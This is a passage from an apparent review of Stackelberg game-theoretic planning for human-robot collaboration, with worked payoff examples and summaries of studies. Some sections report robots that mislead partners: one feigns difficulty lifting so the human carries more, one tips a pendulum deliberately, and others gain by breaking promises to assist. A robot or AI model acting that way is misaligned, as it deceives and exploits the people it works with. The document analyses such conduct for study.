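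One of their examples shows how the robot uses its estimate. The robot picks a certain kind of difficult item correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the required accuracy is 90 per cent. A worker at trust level 5 checks 30 per cent of its picks. If checks catch every error and the worker makes none, accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$ when the robot picks and 1 when the worker does. If the robot picks with probability $q$, average accuracy is $1 - 0.14q$, which stays above 0.9 as long as $q$ is at most 0.71, the value the algorithm selects. A worker at trust level 1 checks 94 per cent of the picks, which takes so long that the robot does better not to pick the item.

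The worker sees whether the robot has picked the item before deciding whether to check. Revealing the outcome of the robot's random choice removes the strategic advantage of randomising, as Conitzer explained, so this does not work as a mixed commitment, though it looks like one. The probability of 0.71 only keeps the average accuracy where it should be.

Liu and colleagues tested the design with a model checker, a program that calculates how likely a formal model is to reach a given outcome. They took settings from earlier surveys on trust and from the data sheet of TORU, a robot that works with people in a Zalando warehouse. Over 100 rounds, efficiency was 20.24 per cent higher and fatigue 59.40 per cent lower than with a robot that ignored trust, but there was some loss of accuracy. The robot that ignored trust left every difficult item to the worker, so part of the gain probably comes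 from giving the robot more of the work. A robot that considered trust but looked only at the current round came within about 1 per cent of the design's efficiency, though its worker was more tired.

In this model, trust is an opinion about how well the robot performs. It falls, for example, when the robot leaves an item to the worker. A robot that announced it would leave all damaged labels to the worker, and always did so, would therefore lose trust even though it kept its commitment.

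### Stackelberg Q-learning

In a long task, the value of a choice depends on everything that follows, which is too much for designers to write in a payoff table. Some planners therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error. Human-robot planners have borrowed their method from work on pairs of robots. Zhao, Shi and Zhu (2024), in *Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Learning for Collaborative Assembly Task Planning*, applied it to eight simulated assembly tasks. In one, two robots attach a bracket with eight bolts, which takes 18 jobs. Only the leader can do some of these jobs, only the follower can do others, either robot can do a third group, and the rest need both together. Each robot earns 2 points for joining the other in a joint job and 1 for choosing a suitable job of its own. It loses a point for choosing an unsuitable job or the same job as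 its partner.

The method builds on Q-learning, which stores estimates, called Q-values, of the total reward that will follow from a given action in a given situation, with later rewards counting for less. In the Stackelberg version, each robot $i$ has its own Q-values, which depend on both robots' actions. $Q^i(s, a^L, a^F)$ is the total reward robot $i$ can expect if the leader takes action $a^L$ and the follower takes action $a^F$ in situation $s$. The method learns these values by repeating the following steps.

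1. Both robots observe the situation $s$, which consists of the jobs that are available at the moment.
2. For each action open to the leader, the program finds the reply with the highest Q-value for the follower. It then finds the leader's action with the highest Q-value for the leader, given that reply:

$$a^{L*} = \arg\max_{a^L}\ Q^L\bigl(s, a^L, \arg\max_{a^F} Q^F(s, a^L, a^F)\bigr).$$

3. The robots carry out the resulting pair of actions. Occasionally a robot takes a random action instead, so that it also learns about options that have looked poor so far.
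4. Each robot receives its reward $r^i$, and a new situation $s'$ arises.
5. The program repeats the calculation of step 2 for $s'$, which gives a pair of actions $a'$, and uses it to correct the estimate for the pair $a$ that the robots have just carried out:

$$Q^i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^i(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r^i + \gamma\,Q^i(s',a')\bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience shifts the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts. If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 3, the next situation is worth 2, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the new estimate is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (3 + 1.8) = 3.4$.

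A real assembly task has too many situations to list in a table, so Zhao and colleagues train neural networks to estimate the Q-values. Ordinary deep Q-learning tends to overestimate these values, because the action with the highest estimate is often one that the network overrates. The "double" version reduces this error by giving each robot two networks, one to select actions and another, which changes more slowly, to estimate their value.

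If the Q-values are the payoffs in the work cell, step 2 produces the plain commitment to assist. The method considers only single actions, so it never produces the half-and-half commitment that left the human with 0.5.

The model assumes in step 3 that the commitment is binding. The program carries out the two actions as one unit and never lets the leader choose again after the follower has replied. Suppose a designer made the time steps shorter and added a situation in which the human has cleared the parts and the robot has not yet left its queue. The robot's best action there would be to stay, for 4 points. As learning continued, the human's Q-value for starting the joint job would fall to 0, and the program would settle on the outcome without commitment. With the same payoffs, the algorithm would thus learn to assist or not to assist depending on how short the designer made the time steps.

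The credibility problem does not arise in the assembly tasks, where the two robots' rewards largely align. A leader that abandoned a joint job for one of its own would earn 1 point immediately instead of 2. Leadership helps there by coordinating the robots. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with Nash Q-learning, in which the robots choose simultaneously and sometimes pick the same job, and with independent Q-learning, in which each robot treats the other as part of its surroundings. On the bracket, the Stackelberg pair needed an average of 18.9 steps, compared with 27.5 for Nash Q-learning and 32.2 for independent Q-learning. On the largest task, it needed 78.6 steps and Nash Q-learning needed 136.2, while independent Q-learning reached the 150-step limit. Choosing in turn would have prevented many of those clashes even if the leader's commitment had never been in doubt.

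To choose its action, the leader also needs the follower's Q-values, which Zhao and colleagues provide by having the robots communicate. A human operator can't send Q-values, so a planner that works with people has to estimate or assume them.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-robot collaborative disassembly task planning for retired power battery*, extend the method to human-robot teams that disassemble electric-vehicle batteries. A neural network first assigns jobs to the human or the robot based on each job's complexity and the worker's state. A Stackelberg double deep Q-network then plans the work. In two case studies, it finished sooner and collected more reward than Nash Q-learning, independent Q-learning and ordinary double deep Q-learning, and it coped well with unexpected disturbances. These results measure the quality of the schedule, and they would be the same whether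 the worker believed in the plan or merely did the next job on the list.

*CoNav-UAV* (2026) coordinates two aircraft at different altitudes, with the leader's instructions defining the follower's task. Even though the follower is a machine, recomputing its best response to every policy the leader might adopt would take too long. The system instead trains the two in alternation, and the leader plans against the follower's current policy. That works if the follower's behaviour changes gradually. It would be risky in the work cell, where the human's best response switches from one job to the other when the probability of assistance passes one half.

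### Leaders that plan again every round

A robot can also lead without learning, if it knows how its partner makes decisions. *Stackelberg Strategic Guidance for Heterogeneous Robots Collaboration* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) simulates two robot arms that sort coloured objects into their places. The leader can move objects diagonally and plan ahead, while the follower can move them only horizontally or vertically and considers only the current round. Each arm is rewarded for how close the objects are to their places and penalised for its moves.

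The leader calculates a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, one that remains an equilibrium from every round onwards. It solves the last round it can foresee and then works backwards. In the experiments, it looked two rounds ahead, carried out the first, recommended a move to the follower, and then recalculated. Its plan for the second round was therefore a forecast and did not commit it to that move. This did not harm the follower, which considered only the current round. An operator who set up a panel now because the plan had the robot arriving in the next round would be worse off, because the leader might change that plan when it recalculated.

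With the leader's guidance, the pair finished all ten sorting test cases. Two arms that each maximised their immediate payoff finished six and got stuck repeating the same moves in the other four. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a follower that did not trust the leader. At certain steps, it ignored the leader's recommendation and did what seemed best at the time. Payoffs dropped, but the leader replanned and the arms still finished.

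Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what happens when the follower does not believe the leader. But the programmers decided when the follower would distrust the leader, so the experiment can't show what causes or removes distrust. And the follower doubted whether the leader's advice was good, not whether the leader would do its own part.

Some systems have leaders and followers but no commitment. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility*, simulated a human and a robot carrying a three-metre load past obstacles. They looked for a form of Nash equilibrium in which a single number sets each carrier's share of the responsibility for keeping the load level with both carriers and clear of obstacles. If the human has 5 per cent of the responsibility, the human walks almost straight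 to the goal and the robot takes the long way round, behaving as a follower only because it has more of the work to do. In 200 simulated runs with an unpredictable human, this robot avoided the obstacles 75 per cent of the time. With equal responsibility the figure was 59.5 per cent, because the robot counted on the human to react as well.

### How the systems meet the four conditions

The table sets the systems with fully specified games against the conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

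| System | Leader | Binding | Observation | Response | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Human | Absent, since the leader may adjust | Assumed | Calculated from tuned payoffs | Fixed for safety |
| *Synergy Over Spiral* | Robot | Assumed; enforced for three tasks after a severe failure | Assumed | Assumed to be a best response | Assumed |
| Liu and colleagues | Robot | Assumed | Assumed | Replaced by a probability that depends on trust | Assumed |
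| Zhao and colleagues, assembly | Robot | Assumed within each step | Enforced by communication | Enforced by programming | Enforced by programming |
| Zhao and colleagues, rearrangement | Robot | Assumed within each round | Enforced by communication | Known to the leader; tested with a follower that deviates | Enforced by programming |

None of them tests the binding condition. A test would have to let the leader promise one action, wait until the follower had acted on that promise, and then give the leader a reason to do something else. Zhao and colleagues came close in the assembly study, where they forced the leader to miss some of its turns. The task was still completed in all 40 of the interrupted runs, but the follower saw each missed turn before choosing its own action, so it had not been misled.

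In all of these models, the follower sees the leader perfectly. Lagomarsino and colleagues say that one basic requirement of collaboration is that robots clearly convey what they will do next, which suggests that real robots often don't. Either warehouse model could easily include a simulated worker who misreads the cobot's offer or is looking away when it is made.

The response condition has received the most attention. Liu and colleagues model it most realistically, because their worker is neither perfectly rational nor perfectly predictable. However, their parameters come from surveys about other machines.

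A robot can be programmed to wait its turn, but a person can start at any time. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) allows for this by modelling human-robot interactions in which both may lead or both may follow. A follower chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and a leader plans on the other player doing so. If both lead, each wrongly expects the other to give way. *Task Selection and Planning in Human-Robot Collaborative Processes* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues, 2022) also lets the human and the robot each decide whether to lead or follow. Other researchers have asked people which of the two they prefer as leader.

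None of these studies reports measuring the human's belief that the robot will keep to its plan. The two warehouse models include a variable called trust, but a formula calculates it, and it reflects how useful or accurate the robot has been. In the screw-removal laboratory, the only operator was the leader, so the robot made no commitment for the operator to believe. People also took part in a table-clearing experiment, discussed below, in which the robot and the human wanted the same result.

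In the work cell, an experimenter could easily measure the human's belief $q$ by asking the operator before each joint job how likely the robot is to turn up. The experimenter could then compare the answers with how often the robot does turn up.

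## Commitments when the robot and the human want the same result

A human who knows the payoffs in the work cell should doubt the robot's promise to assist, because the robot gains a point by breaking it. That reason for doubt disappears in a common-payoff game, where both players always receive the same payoff. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied such a game with a real robot arm, in which a human and the robot clear a table together. The human puts cups in a blue bin, the robot puts two bottles in a red one, and every object in a bin is worth one point to both.

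The robot doesn't know where a third, green bin stands, so when it reaches for a bottle it may push the green bin into the blue one and knock the cups off the table. It also can't lift the farther bottle while it has water in it. The human can solve both problems by moving a bin and emptying the bottle. Each entry in the payoff table is the amount that both players receive.

| | Human clears cups | Human also moves a bin | Human also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
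|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot's best commitment is to pick up both bottles, because the human's best response is then to do all three jobs, which earns 4. Once the human has done them, the robot gets 4 by keeping its commitment, 3 by picking up only the nearer bottle and 2 by staying idle, so its temptation is −1.

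The same holds in every common-payoff game. Since the follower's best response maximises the leader's payoff too, the leader's best commitment $x^*$ and the response $y^*$ together earn the highest payoff $U$ in the table. For any other action $\tilde{x}$,

$$U(\tilde{x},y^*)-U(x^*,y^*)\le 0,$$

so the leader can't gain by switching. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) credits Marschak and Radner with this "obvious point" in 1972. Two other difficulties from the work cell also disappear. Ties don't matter, because replies that are equally good for the human are equally good for the robot. Randomising doesn't help either, because the average of several payoffs can't exceed the highest one. A latch that held the robot to its promise would add nothing.

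Leadership can still be valuable, because a common-payoff game may have several Nash equilibria. If the human expects an idle robot and only clears the cups, the robot's best response is to stay idle. Both get 2, and neither gains by changing alone. Garrido-Merchán notes that the gap between such an equilibrium and the best outcome can be arbitrarily large. A leader avoids the bad equilibrium by choosing first. A proof in *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) implies that the guarantee that a leader never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium also covers the follower here.

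### Promises that need no device

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that are not binding and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) proposes two tests of whether a listener should believe a speaker's stated plan. The message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry out the plan once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

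"I will pick up both bottles" passes the first test because a payoff of 4 is more than 3 or 2. It also passes the second, in the sense that the robot never gains by lying. Whatever the robot plans to do, a human who knows the plan can choose the reply that earns the most for both, and a deceived human can't do better. In the work cell, "I will assist" fails both tests. The robot gains by staying at its queue, and a human who wrongly believes the message raises the robot's payoff from 2 to 4.

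Partly aligned interests don't guarantee that a stated intention is credible. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A hunter who says "I will hunt stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, because that leaves more rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the message therefore conveys no information. Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would work anyway.

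Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students in Barcelona, who played for money and sent written messages. In three versions of the stag hunt, senders who announced the cooperative choice then made it 94 per cent of the time, and receivers cooperated just as often. Without messages, players cooperated only 29 to 40 per cent of the time. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player earns more by breaking the promise, whatever the other player does. Most senders still promised to cooperate, but they kept the promise only about one time in ten, and receivers rarely relied on it.

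The written message was equally non-binding in both games, so the difference came from the payoffs. That supports relying on a shared payoff instead of a commitment device, though these promises were between people who could read the payoffs on a sheet of paper. An operator has to know what the payoffs are and that the robot shares them. Someone who doesn't know about the heavy bottle could believe the robot's promise, clear the cups, and end up with 0.

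### Teaching by failing

A leader can correct a partner's mistaken expectations by accepting losses at first. In *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009) analyse a software agent that can't communicate with its partner, where the partner best responds to the agent's last move. In their example, the pair is stuck at 25 points a round when 40 is possible. If the leader switches straight to its part of the best outcome, the pair earns 0, 40 and 40 over the next three rounds. If it goes through an intermediate action, they earn 10, 33 and 40, which is 3 points more in total. Agmon and Stone, in *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates*, show that a leader with several partners may be unable to bring them to the best joint action at all.

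In the model by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot's human partner has the wrong payoff table. The game lasts $T$ rounds. In each round the robot chooses one of its $m$ actions, which are the rows of the table, and the human responds with the action that looks best in their own version of the table. With probability $\alpha$ the human then learns the true payoffs in the row the robot played. Otherwise they learn nothing. They never learn about a row the robot hasn't played. For example, someone who has seen the robot knock the blue bin off the table will move a bin next time, but still has no reason to empty a bottle.

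The robot therefore has to choose between the best payoff now and an action that will teach the human something useful. Write $C_k$ for what row $k$ earns when the human replies in ignorance, and $R_k$ for what it earns when they know the row. If the human learns after replying, and the robot can tell whether they have learned, the most it can expect from round $t$ onwards with an untaught human is

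$$V_t=\max_k\bigl[C_k+\alpha\,(T-t)\,R_k+(1-\alpha)\,V_{t+1}\bigr],$$

with $V_{T+1}=0$. Staying idle teaches nothing, so its value is simply $2+V_{t+1}$.

The table-clearing game had three rounds and $\alpha$ was 0.9. An untaught human only clears the cups. In the last round the robot should stay idle and take 2 points, because there is no time left to benefit from a lesson. With two rounds left, staying idle in both is worth 4, against 3.9 for starting with the nearer bottle and 3.8 for trying both. With three rounds left, the order reverses:

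- trying both bottles is worth $0+0.9\times 8+0.1\times 4=7.6$
- picking up the nearer bottle is worth $1+0.9\times 6+0.1\times 4=6.8$
- staying idle is worth 6

When $\alpha$ is above one half, the robot's best opening for these payoffs is therefore to attempt a lift that it expects to fail.

Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that once the human has learned a row, the optimal policy never explores again and plays the best row the human knows until the end. A better row worth teaching later would have been worth more if taught earlier, when more rounds remained to use it. The program therefore doesn't have to consider every combination of rows the human might know. It compares $m$ actions in each of $T$ rounds, so the computing time grows in proportion to $mT$. The same result holds if the human learns as soon as they see the robot's action, before replying.

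Planning is much harder when the robot can't tell whether the human has learned. For each of the robot's $m$ actions, the human may have learned the corresponding row, may not have, or may have had no chance to, which gives $3^m$ possible situations. With ten actions there are 59,049 situations, whereas a three-round game in which the robot can observe the learning takes 30 comparisons.

This robot reconsiders its choice every round and is free to change it, as the planner in the work cell was. But once the human has learned to prepare for both bottles, the robot gets the same answer each time it recalculates. Its choice is therefore credible, and the human can rely on it to continue even though nothing binds it to do so.

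### Sixty people and two bottles

Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 60 people from a university campus, and each cleared the table three times with the robot. The experimenter explained the available actions and the goal of getting as many objects as possible into the bins, but not the robot's weaknesses. When the lift failed, participants learned that the motors had exceeded their torque limits. For some participants, the robot had to infer from their later actions whether they had learned. For the others, the experimenter asked after each round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and entered the answer into the program.

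In each of these settings, the researchers compared their policy with one that assumed complete adaptation, meaning that a human who learns anything from one row learns every row. That assumption came from earlier work such as *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), in which a person carrying a table with a robot may switch to the robot's way of getting it through a door. The assumption suits tasks in which a person can follow the robot's plan once they have seen it.

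The new policy earned 42 per cent more than complete adaptation when the robot had to infer whether people had learned, and 52 per cent more when it could observe this. When it had to infer learning, the complete-adaptation robot picked up the nearer bottle in round one and tried both in round two, assuming people would know about the water by then. Six out of ten didn't empty the bottle. The robot with the new policy tried both from the start, and 73 per cent of its partners gave the right response in round two. The model had assumed 90 per cent, but everyone had learned by round three. The error didn't affect the robot's first choice, because the failed lift is still the best opening when 0.73 replaces 0.9 in the formula above.

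Several people who gave the right response said they had emptied the bottle because there was time. Three of them did so in round one, before the robot had failed. So a correct response doesn't prove that the person has learned the payoff behind it.

The experiment is good evidence that people learn about the actions they see and don't automatically generalise to others. The size of the advantage depends on the task, though, and the researchers chose one where experience with the nearer bottle teaches people nothing about the farther one. In simulations with randomly generated payoffs, the advantage shrank in long games because the simulated human eventually learned the payoffs under either policy. The study also didn't test a robot that said, "Empty the far bottle, or I can't lift it." That message would be credible because the robot and the human share a payoff, and it might have prevented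 the wasted round.

The experimenter announced the goal and the programmers gave the robot the same one, so participants did not have to work out whether the robot shared it. The results therefore concern how people learn the payoffs once they have reason to think that both players share them.

### A private cost for the second bottle

Now let lifting the second bottle cost the robot $c$ points that the human doesn't pay, perhaps for wear on its motors. After the human has moved the bin and emptied the bottle, the robot gets $4-c$ from picking up both bottles and 3 from picking up only the nearer one. Its temptation is

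$$3-(4-c)=c-1.$$

At a cost of 0.5, the robot still does better by keeping its promise. At a cost of 1.5, it gets 2.5 from lifting both objects and 3 from lifting only one, so the promise is no longer self-enforcing. Even then, most of the payoff is shared, and the robot gains from every object in a bin.

A planner that included the cost from the start would not make the promise. Its best commitment would be to the nearer bottle, which earns each player 3 and is self-enforcing. The human would lose a point compared with the original game, but nobody would have misled them. The greater risk to the human is a cost that appears after the promise, or an announcement that the designers wrote for different payoffs from the ones the planner uses. In either case, the human empties a bottle that the robot leaves on the table.

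The robot can gain from breaking a promise only if the promise leads the human to do more than the truth would. This can happen when the human has private costs too. Let moving the bin cost the human 2.5 and emptying the bottle 0.5, with $c$ still at 1.5. If the human expects the robot to lift only the nearer bottle, they get 0.5 from moving the bin and 1 from leaving it, so they leave it. If they expect the robot to lift both, they get 1 from full preparation and 0 or less from anything short of it, so they prepare fully.

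The robot now gets 2 from staying idle, 1 from honestly announcing the nearer bottle, 2.5 from promising both and keeping the promise, and 3 from promising both and lifting one. Both players still want a clear table, but as in the work cell, the robot would gain by breaking its best commitment, here by half a point. A human who trusts it may end up with 0. A human who expects the robot to break its promise clears only the cups, the robot stays idle, and each gets 2.

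### Where the payoffs come apart

In an example from Losey and Sadigh's *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a human and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each plate earns both players a point, but each player also loses points for their own effort, which rises with the square of the number of plates they carry in a round. When the human knows how much effort carrying takes the robot, the robot carries all four plates, scoring 2.4 to the human's 4. When the human has to infer this from the robot's actions, the robot brings one plate and then stops. The human concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot now scores 2.8 and the human 2, with one plate fewer on the table.

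The robot can do this without making a false statement, by acting as though lifting were difficult and letting the human draw the wrong conclusion. In the table-clearing experiment the robot's failure conveyed a real limitation, but an operator who saw only the failure might not be able to tell whether the limitation was real or feigned. Losey and Sadigh also had ten people balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes tipped it on purpose to make them do more of the work. The participants wrongly concluded that keeping the pendulum upright wasn't the robot's objective, yet they were about as confident that they understood the objective as they were with a robot that always helped.

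People may also be poor at judging how much effort a robot is making. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants reported making more effort themselves when the robot's responses were explicit or incorrect, but they perceived more effort by the robot only when its responses were both explicit and incorrect. An operator is therefore unlikely to work out $c$ by watching the robot.

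Designers can reduce the problem by giving the robot's effort less weight. The allocation system in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) weights human effort more heavily than robot effort, on the grounds that human time and attention are worth more. If designers counted the robot's effort at a tenth of its nominal value, its effort for the second bottle would count as 0.15 instead of 1.5, and the promise would be self-enforcing again.

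A misspecified reward is harder to correct, because the designers may not know that it is wrong. Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that the robot has the true measure of team performance and that the human's table contains the mistakes. If the human objects to emptying the bottle because the water is for someone to drink, the robot's table is the mistaken one, and repeated lessons won't resolve the disagreement. In an assistance game, the robot's payoff is by definition the human's, but until the robot has learned what that payoff is, its planner acts on an estimate. A promise that looks self-enforcing in the human's table may therefore not be self-enforcing in the robot's.

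Team results may not reveal whether a robot shares its human partner's values. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compares robots that work with a human to search a simulated town for threats. When the robot had no good initial estimate of the human's values, learning and adopting them led to high trust and better perceived performance, but objective performance stayed the same. A factory manager who measured only output would have had no reason to prefer the robot that shared its operator's values.

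Throughput targets can give the robot and the operator different payoffs even when the robot does exactly what its owner intends. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who divides effort among projects done with AI. Even when the collaboration works perfectly, the firm wants more effort on each project than the worker does, because each additional project adds an AI cost that only the firm pays. A robot whose payoff is jobs per hour likewise serves the employer's interest, which the operator may only partly share.

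The difference can affect workers, for example in warehouses. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2024), in *Lucy and the chocolate factory*, found that robotics was associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones, and they attribute at least part of the increase to the faster pace. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), some Amazon workers in automated centres reported pick rates two to three times as high as in traditional ones, and the repetitive work left some burnt out. A planner leading a Stackelberg game with the same targets would have the same incentive to favour speed over the operator's comfort, although these robots were not playing such a game.

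As the operator tires during a shift, the gap widens, but the robot gains no reason to break its commitment. Early in the day, emptying the bottle may barely reduce the operator's payoff. Once it reduces that payoff by more than 1 point, the operator would rather the robot lifted only the nearer bottle. But if the robot has committed to lifting both, preparing is still the operator's best response as long as moving the bin and emptying the bottle together reduce the payoff by less than 4. A robot that counts only objects in bins still gets 4 from lifting both and 3 from lifting one, so it will keep its commitment even when the operator would prefer to be released from it.

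## How people respond to a machine that moves first

Most of the planners described so far predict that the operator will choose the best reply. People don't always do so, as the table-clearing experiment showed, and researchers have since tested how they respond to machines in other games and tasks.

The results cover three separate questions: whether people follow a machine, in that their choices change as the model predicts; whether they prefer following it to leading; and whether they believe it will keep its commitment. An operator who starts the joint job in the work cell is following the robot, but may be doing so only because a supervisor insists, and may still expect to be left alone with the panel.

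### A cursor, a bar and a hidden number

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested people's responses with a very simple game. They ran three experiments online, each with 20 new participants, who moved a cursor left or right to keep a black bar as small as possible. The size of the bar depended on the cursor's position, $x$, and on a second number, $y$, which a computer program chose and the screen never showed. The bar represented the participant's cost, $C_H$, and the program had a cost of its own, $C_M$:

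$$C_H=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac{7}{30}y^2-\tfrac13xy+\tfrac{2}{15}x-\tfrac{22}{75}y+\tfrac{12}{125},\qquad C_M=\tfrac12y^2+x^2-xy.$$

A cost is the opposite of a payoff, so lower is better. The two sides' interests overlap only partly. The participant's cost is lowest when $x$ is 0.1 and $y$ is 0.7, and the program's is lowest when both are 0. The formulas give these costs for the outcomes that the experiments aimed at:

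| Outcome | $x$ | $y$ | Participant's cost | Program's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, human leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Mutually consistent conjectures | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Program's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the program kept adjusting $y$ during each 40-second trial to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting, $y$ stayed at −0.2, which made −0.2 the best cursor position too, and participants settled close to it. At the fastest setting, $y$ copied the cursor almost instantly, so participants moved both numbers at once. If $y=x$, their cost simplifies to $0.4x^2-0.16x+0.096$, which is lowest at 0.2, and they settled close to that.

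The participants had become Stackelberg leaders, although they never saw the program that followed them. The program's speed determined who led, because a person can choose the outcome when a machine reacts at once to whatever they do. A robot that replans many times a second may therefore be the follower in practice, even if its designers call it the leader.

In the second experiment, the program chose a rule that set $y$ to a multiple of $x$ plus a constant, and kept to it for a 20-second trial. In the next trial, it changed only the constant. It compared the two trials to estimate how strongly the participant reacted to $y$, then adopted the best rule for itself given that estimate. A measured reaction of −0.2, for example, raised the multiplier from 1 to 1.17. In theory, repeating this leads to an outcome in which each side correctly anticipates the other's reactions, which economists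 call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. After ten rounds, the multiplier and the participants' reactions matched the prediction, but the positions had moved only part of the way from the human-led equilibrium to the predicted one.

This change favoured the participants. At the predicted end point, the program's cost is about twice its starting value, although its estimates were accurate and it chose the best rule for itself at every step. The work-cell planner that recomputes its best action each cycle ends up worse off in a similar way.

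The third experiment used a different method. The program set $y=Lx$ for one trial, used a slightly different $L$ in the next, and then moved $L$ in whichever direction had lowered its own cost. Under this rule, the part of the participant's cost that is proportional to $x$ is

$$\Bigl(\tfrac{2}{15}-\tfrac{22}{75}L\Bigr)x.$$

It vanishes when $L$ is 5/11, and the bar is then smallest with the cursor at 0. That makes $y$ zero too, which is the program's optimum. This is a reverse Stackelberg game, like the one in which the robot committed to a separate reply for each of the human's choices. The program approached the solution without access to the participant's cost formula, so a leader doesn't always need a good estimate of the follower's payoffs.

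Participants clearly moved away from 0.2. Chasnov and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' final positions and the program's optimum, but the P-values were 0.07 for the cursor and 0.06 for $y$, so this is weak evidence that the 20 people reached it. At that optimum, a participant's cost is 0.096, compared with 0.080 where the experiment started. The program gained by making participants worse off, though they were still better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

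### Steering without a promise

In the third experiment, the program was committed to its rule throughout each trial because the software applied it whatever the participant did. But participants never saw the rule or received any promise. They found a good position by moving the cursor and watching the bar, so they responded to the consequences of the commitment without having to believe in it.

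That is good evidence for the response condition in a game of this kind. Chasnov and colleagues also steered participants towards the program's optimum from a different starting rule, and towards other optima. This was possible because participants could move a cursor through hundreds of positions in one trial, and a bad position did no harm, since everyone received the same 2 dollars. In the work cell, an operator has to clear the parts and set up the panel to find out just once whether the robot will come, and until then can only go by what they expect.

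The program also made no promise, and once both numbers were 0, no other value of $y$ would have lowered its cost. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can lead people to an outcome that the machine would gain nothing by leaving. Getting people to rely on a machine that would gain by leaving is harder.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) followed up the first experiment with new formulas and five speeds. In the basic version, participants saw a circle that grew with their cost. Thirty people played each of three variants, and a fast program again shifted play from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led one. Another 30 people saw a small map around the cursor, with 49 dots shaded to show the cost at nearby positions. With the map, play shifted back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for the participants.

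This is probably because the map showed the cost of each nearby position as if the program's action would stay the same, but a fast program changes its action as soon as the cursor moves. People who followed the map took the machine's action as given, as players do in a Nash equilibrium, and so missed the benefit of leading. A screen in the work cell that showed only the robot's current position would have the same defect. It would show the robot at its queue, which suggests working alone, even if the robot were committed to coming over once the parts were clear.

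### Noisy choices

People sometimes choose the worse option, especially when the difference is small. A quantal response model represents this by giving every action some probability and better actions a higher one. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses this model for a Stackelberg follower. Each action's probability is proportional to $\exp(-\lambda J)$, where $J$ is the action's cost to the follower and $\lambda$ measures how precisely the follower chooses. At $\lambda=0$ the leader's action has no effect on the follower's choice. As $\lambda$ grows, the choice approaches an exact best response.

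In the work cell, if the robot assists with probability $p$, the joint job is worth $2p-1$ points more to the human than working alone. With $k$ for the precision, the human starts the joint job with probability

$$h(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(2p-1)}}.$$

The robot's expected payoff is still $2-p+2h(p)$, which is highest where $2h'(p)=1$. Since $h'(p)=2k\,h(1-h)$, the condition becomes

$$h(1-h)=\frac{1}{4k}.$$

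At $k=2$, the robot does best by assisting with probability $p=0.94$, which leads the human to start the joint job with probability $h=0.85$ and gives the robot an average of 2.77 points. Under a plan based on an exact best response, the robot would assist only half the time. This human would then start the joint job only half the time, and the robot would average 2.5 points instead of the predicted 3.5.

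| Precision $k$ | Robot's best $p$ | Human starts joint job | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 85% | 2.77 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 95% | 3.11 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 99% | 3.37 | 0.61 |
| Exact best response | 0.50 | 100% | 3.50 | 0.50 |

People who choose most precisely get the least help, because the robot can offer them barely enough to make the joint job worthwhile. Less predictable people need a stronger incentive. At $k=2$, the robot loses less than 0.01 points by always assisting, so that commitment is almost the best one available. It is also much easier to explain to an operator than a commitment to assist with probability 0.94.

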